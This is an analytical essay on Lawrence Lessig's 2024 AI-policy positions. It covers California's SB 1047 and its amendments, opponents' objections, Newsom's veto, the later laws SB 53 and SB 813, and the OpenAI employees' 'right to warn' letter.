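# Lawrence Lessig's AI safety advocacy: objections and replies

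## What did Lessig support, and who objected?

Lawrence Lessig, born in 1961, is an American legal scholar who teaches at Harvard Law School and is best known for his work on copyright and the internet. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) he argued that the design of software governs what people can do online, much as statutes do elsewhere. In 2001 he founded Creative Commons, a nonprofit whose standard licences let authors give everyone permission to copy and adapt their work. He also led the legal challenge to a federal law that lengthened the term of copyright, and lost at the Supreme Court. He formerly served on the boards of the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for the freedom to run, study, change and share programs, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group. He later turned to money in politics, launching Mayday PAC in 2014, a crowdfunded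 committee that backed congressional candidates who favoured campaign finance reform. In 2015 he sought the Democratic presidential nomination on the same issue, but withdrew before the primaries.

In the summer of 2024, Lessig took public positions on three questions about advanced AI. In June, he represented former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, who wanted AI companies to grant a "right to warn" that would protect staff who raise concerns about risk, including in public as a last resort. In July, he argued that some future AI models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download. In August, he backed SB 1047, a California bill on safety rules for developers of the largest AI models.

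Lessig supported the bill in a joint letter dated 7 August, which he signed with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. TIME reported that the four told California's legislative leaders and its governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill was the "bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". In a separate email to TIME, Lessig wrote that no place was better suited than California to take an early lead, because so many of the top AI firms are based there.

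His view on downloadable models was the hardest to reconcile with his past. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, adjusting the weights by training on more data, which can remove the developer's safeguards. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can monitor how customers use the model and shut it off, but it loses that control over copies once it publishes the weights. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and users downloaded Llama 3 some 20 million times within four months of its release, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Journalists and politicians usually call such models "open source",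 but "open-weight" is more exact because a developer can release the weights without releasing the training data and code.

The freedom to modify and redistribute software is the central aim of free-software advocates, and Lessig had defended it for two decades. Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, the report of a July interview with him, introduced him as a legend of the free and open software community who now thought the risks of openness might be too great. He granted in the interview that current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk. His support for SB 1047 is less surprising given his years of work on the influence of money on legislation, his other main subject, because venture capital firms were campaigning against the bill.

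### SB 1047 in its final form

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

The bill applied only to "covered models", which the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A model had to meet both the computing and cost thresholds, so one that became cheap to train would no longer be covered, however much computing it used. From 2027 a state agency could revise the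 computing thresholds by regulation, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation. In June 2024 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the computing needed to qualify.

Developers had to guard against "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included the same scale of loss from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

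Starting before training, a developer had to protect its model against theft and misuse, and write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for the risk of critical harm, what safeguards it would apply, and when it would shut the model down. The standard throughout was reasonable care, which in ordinary negligence law means doing what a careful developer would do about a foreseeable risk. The developer then had to follow the protocol as written, name senior staff responsible for it, review it every year, and publish a copy with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

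The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which opponents called a "kill switch". In the final text, this meant stopping the training of a covered model and shutting down any covered model or derivative that the developer controlled. The requirement didn't apply to copies that other people had downloaded. The committee's June draft was less clear on this, because it covered only those derivatives the developer controlled but set no such limit for the covered model itself. TIME reported on 7 August that the exemption for models outside the developer's control was already in place.

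Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. A senior officer had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of release, and another each year. The developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the attorney general within 72 hours. From January 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

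The whistleblower section barred developers from stopping or punishing an employee who took concerns to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks had the same protection. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. The section protected disclosures to officials and within the company but not to the press, so the bill stopped short of what Lessig's clients wanted.

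The attorney general was responsible for enforcement and could sue for damages, a court order or a civil penalty. For a first violation, the penalty was capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 per cent. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those caps would be about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety.

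### The amendments of August 2024

Several of these provisions were only weeks old when the legislature voted. Wiener substantially amended the bill on 15 August, eight days after Lessig and the three scientists sent their letter. The committee's June analysis has the earlier wording, and a summary of the July draft by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still includes both the "reasonable assurance" standard and the proposed new regulator. The table compares that earlier wording with the text that went to the governor.

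| Provision | Before the August amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | The safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer had a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
| Compliance filings | A senior officer certified compliance under penalty of perjury | A senior officer signed a statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
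| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division received the filings and could adjust the computing thresholds | No Division; filings went to the attorney general, and the thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million |

All four changes are in the enrolled bill, though some went further than others. The bill replaced a duty to give reasonable assurance, which means vouching for a result, with a duty to take reasonable care, which is a standard of conduct that courts have long experience of applying. The earlier draft said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", so the difference is smaller than the words suggest. The final text also listed what a court should weigh: the quality of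 the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. But the bill also barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and that rule did not mention care. The amendment therefore softened the duties around testing and safeguards more than the restriction on release.

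Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, noted in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency still applied after the perjury clause was removed. The amendments eliminated the Division but kept a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the agency's work, and expanded it from five members to nine. The bill became more demanding in one respect, because developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of sending them only to the Division.

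The $10 million threshold mattered most to people who build on other companies' models. Anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning a covered model was not a "developer" and, as Calvin put it, had no obligations under the bill. The same figure appears in the definition of a "covered model derivative", so, read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million is neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. This was almost certainly unintended, and it may not have mattered much in practice, because the original developer still had to test for the risks of later modification, and the bill counted fine-tuning of any size as modification.

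Wiener also narrowed the civil penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. In a July letter, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had asked for a bill that held companies responsible for catastrophes they caused and dropped enforcement before any harm occurred. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. The amendments met its request only in part, since the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous release in advance.

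The joint letter defended the July version of the bill, and many of the best-known objections were to that version or an earlier one. Lessig's main reply to the bill's critics came later and concerned the amended text. These dates matter when judging the dispute because an objection that was accurate in July, such as one about perjury, could be out of date by September.

### Passage, veto and opponents

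The Senate approved an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate, which had to vote again on the amended text, approved it by 30 to 9 the next day. Slightly different figures also circulate because Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 on the day, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the final Senate vote as 29 to 9, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The roll call on FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 Assembly members in favour.

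Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size, and the legislature did not override him. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 with Anthropic's support. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed amendments that included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

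The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator were prominent opponents of SB 1047. Meta also opposed the bill, as did a business coalition around the California Chamber of Commerce. The coalition confirmed in a late August letter, published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), that the amendments had not changed its position. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Organisations that develop or defend open-source software objected, as did academics such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Others thought the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent were too speculative to legislate about. The opponents criticised the bill and mostly did not mention Lessig.

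## Would SB 1047 have burdened startups to prevent speculative harms?

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) set out the economic case against SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August 2024. The firm argued that the bill would reach startups, expose their officers to prosecution for perjury, create new civil liability, leave key terms undefined and violate the US Constitution. It was responding to the July draft, which Wiener amended thirteen days later, and did not mention Lessig. The firm had an interest in the outcome, since its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, but most of its claims concerned the bill's wording and can be checked against it.

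### Which companies would have had to comply?

Wiener had said that startups were safe because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The firm replied that the training costs of even early-stage startups "routinely exceed this threshold". It pointed out that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

The amount a startup raises is a poor measure of what one model costs. The bill counted only the cost of computing used to train a single model, at market cloud prices. Investors' money also pays for salaries, failed experiments, serving customers and several generations of models. A startup could raise $150 million, spend $100 million training five models at $20 million each, and never be covered by the bill.

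Suppose a larger company then spends $120 million on computing for one model and uses more than 10^26 operations. The result is a covered model, so the company must write a safety protocol, hire an auditor and file statements with the attorney general, and a first violation that causes harm could cost it up to $12 million. If the startup now spends $5 million fine-tuning the larger company's model, it still has no duties, because the threshold for fine-tuning is $10 million. The law might still affect the startup indirectly, because the larger company has to consider how customers could modify its model and might restrict what they can do with it. But the firm's complaint that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law no longer applied after the amendments.

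The firm also called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon catch many startups. It noted that the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and that at least three models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none sixteen months earlier. However, 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. Google, Meta and probably OpenAI had used that much to train the three models from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26. Wiener's office said the bill would cover only models substantially more powerful than any that then existed, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

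Andreessen Horowitz compared the thresholds to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that were slower than a modern phone. Those controls depended on speed alone, whereas SB 1047 also set a minimum training cost, so models would have dropped out of the bill's coverage as computing got cheaper. The firm's prediction has not held up well. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Few startups train larger models than Anthropic does.

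*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which Lessig signed on 7 August, was more accurate on this point. It described $100 million as "out of reach for all but the largest startups", acknowledging that a few would qualify. It added that the bill had no licensing regime, let companies assess their own risks, and did not impose strict liability, which would have made them liable for a catastrophe however careful they had been.

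The cost of compliance is harder to estimate, because neither Andreessen Horowitz nor the four professors gave a figure. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that companies like Google could set up compliance systems much more easily than startups could. That is true of most regulation, and Lemley also wrongly described the bill as applying to "all AI projects". Anthropic expected to be covered, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom after the amendments that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", techyes reported. Lessig left out the word "likely" when he cited Anthropic's view in The Nation.

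### Perjury, liability and the Constitution

The July draft required a senior officer to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might cause and how likely the company's precautions were to fail. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that perjury had to be wilful, but argued that officers could not safely swear to such uncertain judgments. It also argued that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements useless. The amendments removed the perjury clause but did not fully answer the worry about useless statements, since an officer still had to sign one covering the same judgments.

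On civil liability, the firm argued that developers had little exposure under existing law because contracts govern most software, and courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss where a contract applies. In an op-ed on 30 August, *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) replied that software licences do not override the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, and asked what other industry may sell a product that creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Lessig had the stronger argument on compensation, because the rule the firm cited concerns financial loss, while the victims of a chemical attack would be physically injured and would have no contract with the developer.

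But the firm was right that the bill added something new. Negligence law mostly applies after an injury, while SB 1047 required protocols, audits and filings beforehand and let the attorney general ask a court to block a release. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers.

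The charge of vagueness was partly out of date by the time the legislature voted, because "reasonable care" had replaced "reasonable assurance", the phrase the firm found most obscure. Eight trade associations and policy groups raised a different problem in a letter to Newsom of 27 August, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They pointed out that large customers negotiate private discounts on cloud computing, so the "average market price" used to value a training run would be hard to establish. The bill let developers make their own reasonable estimate. A company spending close to $100 million on a training run might still have worried about this, but a startup spending $20 million would not.

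The constitutional argument rested on the Commerce Clause, which courts read as limiting a state's power to burden trade with other states. Andreessen Horowitz invoked a test under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The firm put the benefits at "essentially nil", so the argument only works for someone who already agrees that the bill would prevent very little. The firm also cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about California's rules for pork, in which most of the justices kept the test but California won.

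Its other constitutional point was stronger. The four professors said that the bill applied to developers "doing business in California", and Wiener said much the same, but the bill's definition of "developer" covers anyone who trains a covered model, with no such condition. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders and might have read the condition into the bill, but the drafters had left it out. Because the bill was vetoed, no court considered the question.

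### Should the law punish misuse instead?

The eight groups acknowledged the amendments but said the bill still had its main fault, that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". They wanted laws that held bad actors directly responsible. Andreessen Horowitz had likewise argued that making biological weapons and attacking computer networks were already crimes.

Holding users rather than developers responsible is sensible for most harms, because the person who decides to commit a fraud is easier to blame than the company whose software helped. It works less well for critical harms, because someone willing to kill thousands of people is hard to deter, could never pay for the damage, and may be out of reach in another country. The bill also covered harm caused by models acting with little human oversight, where there may be no bad actor to punish.

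In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo (2024) proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. This was a better alternative, since instructions are useless without materials. It would help against biological and chemical attacks but not cyberattacks, which need no special materials. Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms would gain influence over the regulator and use it to protect their position. This is an odd objection to pair with the claim that the bill would overwhelm startups, though different opponents stressed each. The bill did bar members of its oversight board from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

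Lessig's main argument in The Nation was that the bill asked for very little that companies had not already promised. Every company building models of the size it covered would say it had safety protocols. In his words, the bill "makes real what the companies say they are already doing" by adding outside auditors and whistleblower protections. He thought companies opposed it because they wanted safety to stay optional.

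The argument is partly right. A company that already tests its models carefully would spend little more under the law, which would matter mainly when a company was tempted to cut corners. But a duty that a court enforces burdens a company more than a promise it can revise, even if it means to keep the promise, because its lawyers have to consider how a judge would see each decision after something has gone wrong. SB 1047 would also have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which goes beyond requiring a company to follow its own protocol. A company could therefore object to the bill even if it planned to keep its promises.

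### Were the risks hypothetical?

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, the same day as the four professors' letter. She called the bill "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical existential risks at the expense of demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation. She also said there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom for a veto. Their letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, made the same complaint and also objected to the bill's focus on "extreme misuse scenarios". They argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were still at an early stage.

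Lessig treated two letters as one. He told readers that members of Congress had written to Wiener, but the phrase he quoted about extreme misuse comes from the letter to Newsom. The error is minor because the letters made similar arguments.

Lessig was only half right when he corrected the members about federal guidance. Lofgren had written that the bill required firms to "adhere to" voluntary guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that this guidance did not yet exist. Lessig replied that developers only had to "consider" it and that NIST had begun to supply it. The bill's final text supports him on what developers had to do, but it also required a state agency to issue binding audit rules consistent with NIST's guidance, which would have given that guidance some force. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate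 Bill 1047*, conceded that NIST had so far published only a draft. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, made the same two corrections as Lessig in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the eight members, who had made the same claim as Lofgren in their letter.

Lessig had three answers to the charge that the risks were hypothetical. He first addressed the complaint that the bill ignored other dangers, comparing it to rejecting a wildfire bill because it did nothing about floods. The comparison seems right because California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, and Newsom signed 17 of them, including laws on deepfakes.

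He then pointed out that the bill was aimed at practical harms, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and not directly at extinction. The bill's definition of critical harm supports this. Opponents may have been thinking more of the bill's supporters than of its text, since the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that backed the bill, had organised a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

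His third answer compared AI to bioengineering. He wrote that there is little evidence of mass casualties from bioengineering either, and that nobody thinks this is a reason to leave it unregulated. The analogy shows that lawmakers need not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but not that SB 1047 was worth having, because a precaution can be too burdensome even when the risk is real.

Whether the law would have been worth its cost depends on the size of the harm. Lessig gave "a 10 percent chance in 10 years" as an example of how people describe these risks. At that probability, a harm of $500 million, the smallest amount of damage the bill counted as critical, means an expected loss of $50 million over the decade. If the law removed a fifth of the risk, it would save $10 million. If five developers each spent $1 million a year complying, it would cost $50 million, more than it saved. But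 if the harm were $10 billion, the same law would save $200 million, more than it cost. The law's effect and the compliance cost are invented here, but anyone defending or attacking the bill on these grounds needs to estimate both. Neither Lessig nor the members of Congress did.

Lessig asked, "when did members of Congress become experts in AI?" This was unfair to Lofgren, whose committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus, and one could ask the same of Lessig, a law professor. His underlying point was that only someone certain that the harms could not happen would have no reason to act. But Lofgren had not claimed certainty, only that the evidence was too thin to justify the bill's requirements, and she could believe that while still thinking the harms possible.

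Some investors dismissed the bill as a response to "science fiction scenarios". The four professors replied that the risks were probable enough to justify safety testing, and that if they were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. The second half of this reply is weak, because a company has to pay for the tests, the auditor and the lawyers even if the harm never happens.

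Others attacked the people behind the bill. Wiener complained to Lofgren that opponents regularly called its supporters "doomers", a dismissive label for people who think advanced AI may cause catastrophe. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporting organisations with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk from AI seriously, with "EA just doing EA things". After the veto, Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". None of these remarks was about Lessig in particular. The "doomer" label may fairly describe some supporters' views, but it is irrelevant to whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

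The evidence has shifted in favor of the bill's supporters since then. According to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, experts whom Newsom commissioned after the veto reported in June 2025 that evidence of AI contributing to weapons risks had grown since their draft that March, and that developers were reporting "capability jumps" in this area. This makes it harder to call the risk speculative, but it doesn't show how much SB 1047 would have reduced it.

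### Did money defeat the bill?

Lessig wrote that the fight was really about the "same-as-it-ever-was power of money in American politics". His evidence was that there had been "an extraordinary lobbying effort", that the companies resisting the bill admitted the risks, and that the arguments against it were bad. He did not give lobbying totals or donations to the members of Congress who opposed the bill, though readers might expect them given his career.

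Companies with money at stake campaigned hard against the bill, and the members' arguments resembled theirs. That resemblance doesn't show that money shaped the members' views, because people can reach the same conclusion without being paid to. There was also money on the other side. Fortune noted that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with ties to effective altruism, funded the Center for AI Safety. Lessig said in advance that the bill's failure would "signal yet again" that America could not address even its gravest threats. But the legislature had just passed it by wide margins despite the lobbying, so to show that money decided the outcome, he would have needed evidence that it influenced Newsom.

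### The veto and later laws

On 17 September, Newsom expressed concern about the bill's "outsized impact" and its effect on the competitiveness of California's AI industry, according to Covington & Burling. Twelve days later, he gave different reasons in his veto message. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

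Newsom feared that the bill would miss dangerous models, which was almost the reverse of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that it would cover too many companies. He also disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", and said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But like Lofgren, he wanted regulation to rest on better evidence.

His remark about high-risk settings suits a law on discrimination, where it matters whether a company uses a model to write poems or to screen job applicants. It suits SB 1047 less well, because someone could get help with a biological weapon from an ordinary chatbot. His criticism of the size threshold looks stronger now than it did in 2024. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Kaplan wrote, the bill would have exempted them, including some of the most capable models in the world. A state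 agency could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million floor. The bill's two thresholds imply a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, and at that price a model below 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million. So the floor that Lessig and the other professors cited to reassure startups would also have exempted frontier models as training became more efficient.

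SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047, became law on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that reviewed it, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers would write their own safety protocols, publish them and have to follow them. This is close to what Lessig had said SB 1047 would do. Developers must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. But SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care and no ban on unreasonably risky releases.

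SB 53 does not require audits. A July 2025 draft would have required them from 2030, a delay that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said would give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026, so Andreessen Horowitz had a point when it complained that auditors lacked agreed standards. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, under SB 315, a 2026 law whose audit requirement begins in 2028.

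In April 2025, Lessig joined Hinton, Bengio, Russell and 17 others in supporting another California bill, SB 813. Fathom (2025), the organisation that sponsored the bill, published their letter. Under the bill, private bodies approved by the attorney general would set safety standards and certify developers who chose to take part. In return, those developers would receive what the signatories called "certain legal protections".

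Under SB 813, a developer would have a complete defence to any claim short of intentional misconduct if its model was certified when it injured someone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "civil immunity". The committee's analysts warned that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses that were not their fault. They also noted that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, and that these bodies would audit their own independence from the industry. The Consumer Attorneys of California and the California Chamber of Commerce both opposed the bill.

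This fits poorly with Lessig's op-ed, in which he said there was no good reason to exempt software developers from the ordinary duty of care. A defender of the bill could answer that certification required "heightened care", so developers would have to earn their protection. But if a certifier missed a dangerous flaw, the victim would have no claim for negligence. According to the analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)*, by May 2025 legislators had reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. That version fits much better with what Lessig wrote in 2024.

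Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with a law that creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029. The final SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organisations to verify AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still being developed.

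## Should AI employees be free to disclose risks to the public?

Lessig was already representing former OpenAI employees when he backed SB 1047. In May 2024 Vox published OpenAI's terms for departing staff. Lessig then offered to represent Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned the month before, and Kokotajlo passed his name to others. By mid-June Lessig was representing 15 former OpenAI employees, he told Gazetteer SF. He charged them nothing, but he was still their lawyer, so his public statements on the right to warn are best read as arguments for his clients as well as his own opinion.

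### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity units that entitled them to a share of future profits. When people left, the company asked them to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The promise was permanent, and people who signed could not reveal that they had. Kokotajlo refused, though he stood to lose about $1.7 million in equity, which he put at roughly 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers.

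Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X the day after the Vox story that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he had not known about the terms and was embarrassed by them. Vox then reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the terms. The company told former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity and did not intend to enforce the agreements. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in a June 2024 blog post, *OpenAI #8*, that this is very different from revoking the agreements. OpenAI later said it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May.

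Lessig thought the threat had no legal basis. He told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, and that an employer cannot withhold wages until a departing worker signs a new agreement. But OpenAI's profit units were not ordinary stock options, and the company backed down before any court ruled on whether they counted as wages.

Even if Lessig was right, Kokotajlo was not free to say everything he knew, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee whose comments Mowshowitz quoted, explained that confidentiality already forbids criticism based on what someone saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. With his equity safe, Kokotajlo could call OpenAI reckless, but he could not publish an internal document to prove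 it.

Whistleblower law did not fill the gap, because California's general statute protects employees who report violations of the law, and many AI risks involve no violation. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, gave the example of a company whose tests reveal that users can bypass a new model's safeguards and have it carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds weak safeguards, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. It is unclear whether any of this is illegal, so an employee who reported it to a government agency might have no remedy if the company fired her.

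Some employees can present a safety problem as a financial one. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee whom Lessig also represented, used Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protections by claiming that Facebook had misled investors. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that potential whistleblowers did not want to guess whether their concern was financial enough to qualify.

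### The four principles

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did signed anonymously. Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who would join Lessig in backing SB 1047 two months later, endorsed it. Lessig represented the group but did not sign. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

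1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
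4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In Bullock and Arnold's example, the first and third principles would let the employee say publicly that the release was reckless and the safeguards weak. Only the fourth would protect her if she published the test results. Mowshowitz called the first three "entirely uncontroversial" and thought the fourth was "asking a lot".

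The signatories limited the fourth principle by accepting that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one existed. Until then, employees would remain free to go to the public. OpenAI had run an anonymous hotline since April, but the signatories could have called it inadequate because they wanted a process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation. They did not say who would judge whether a process was adequate or had failed. The fourth principle also lacked the protection for trade secrets that they had written into the third.

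### Would disclosure do more harm than good?

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, told the letter's signatories that they were making a serious mistake. He agreed that whistleblower protections should exist in some form, but objected that leaks from AI companies can be dangerous even when well-intentioned, and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal whatever they saw fit. He would have accepted a right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material. He was criticizing the letter, and the long passages Mowshowitz quotes from his posts do not mention Lessig.

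Disclosure can be dangerous. For example, publishing a model's answers to prove that it can help make a pathogen also publishes the instructions. But much of what would embarrass a careless company, such as a skipped test, is harmless to reveal. Achiam's point therefore supports limits on what an employee may publish, but those limits could be much narrower than a ban on revealing anything confidential. "Carte blanche" was also an exaggeration, given the conditions in the letter, although it was more accurate while companies had no adequate process for raising concerns.

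Achiam's other argument was about trust. He wrote that staff at AI companies had long been free to talk in public about catastrophe, and that their leaders supported this on the understanding that nobody shared confidential information. If safety researchers claimed a right to break that rule, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. The researchers would then know less about the risks and be less able to warn others.

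Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into discussions of product launches knowing that she might delay them. Her experience is evidence that people will tolerate a colleague who objects internally, but little evidence that they would tolerate one who might publish what she heard. However, the four current OpenAI employees withheld their names from a letter that revealed no secrets, which is hard to reconcile with Achiam's account of how freely staff could speak.

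Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, argued that the public could not tell whether AI companies were keeping their voluntary safety commitments. An employee who discovered a broken commitment could complain only to the company that had broken it. According to Mowshowitz, two other signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, saw the fourth principle mainly as an incentive for companies to build a reporting process that worked, which could prevent most public disclosures.

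Mowshowitz accepted much of this but still thought the fourth principle would do more harm than good. He preferred to protect people who disclose risks from lawsuits and blacklisting, but not necessarily from being fired. He thought that in an extreme case, an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. This compromise addresses Achiam's most serious worries, but it leaves the public dependent on warnings from people who can afford to lose their jobs.

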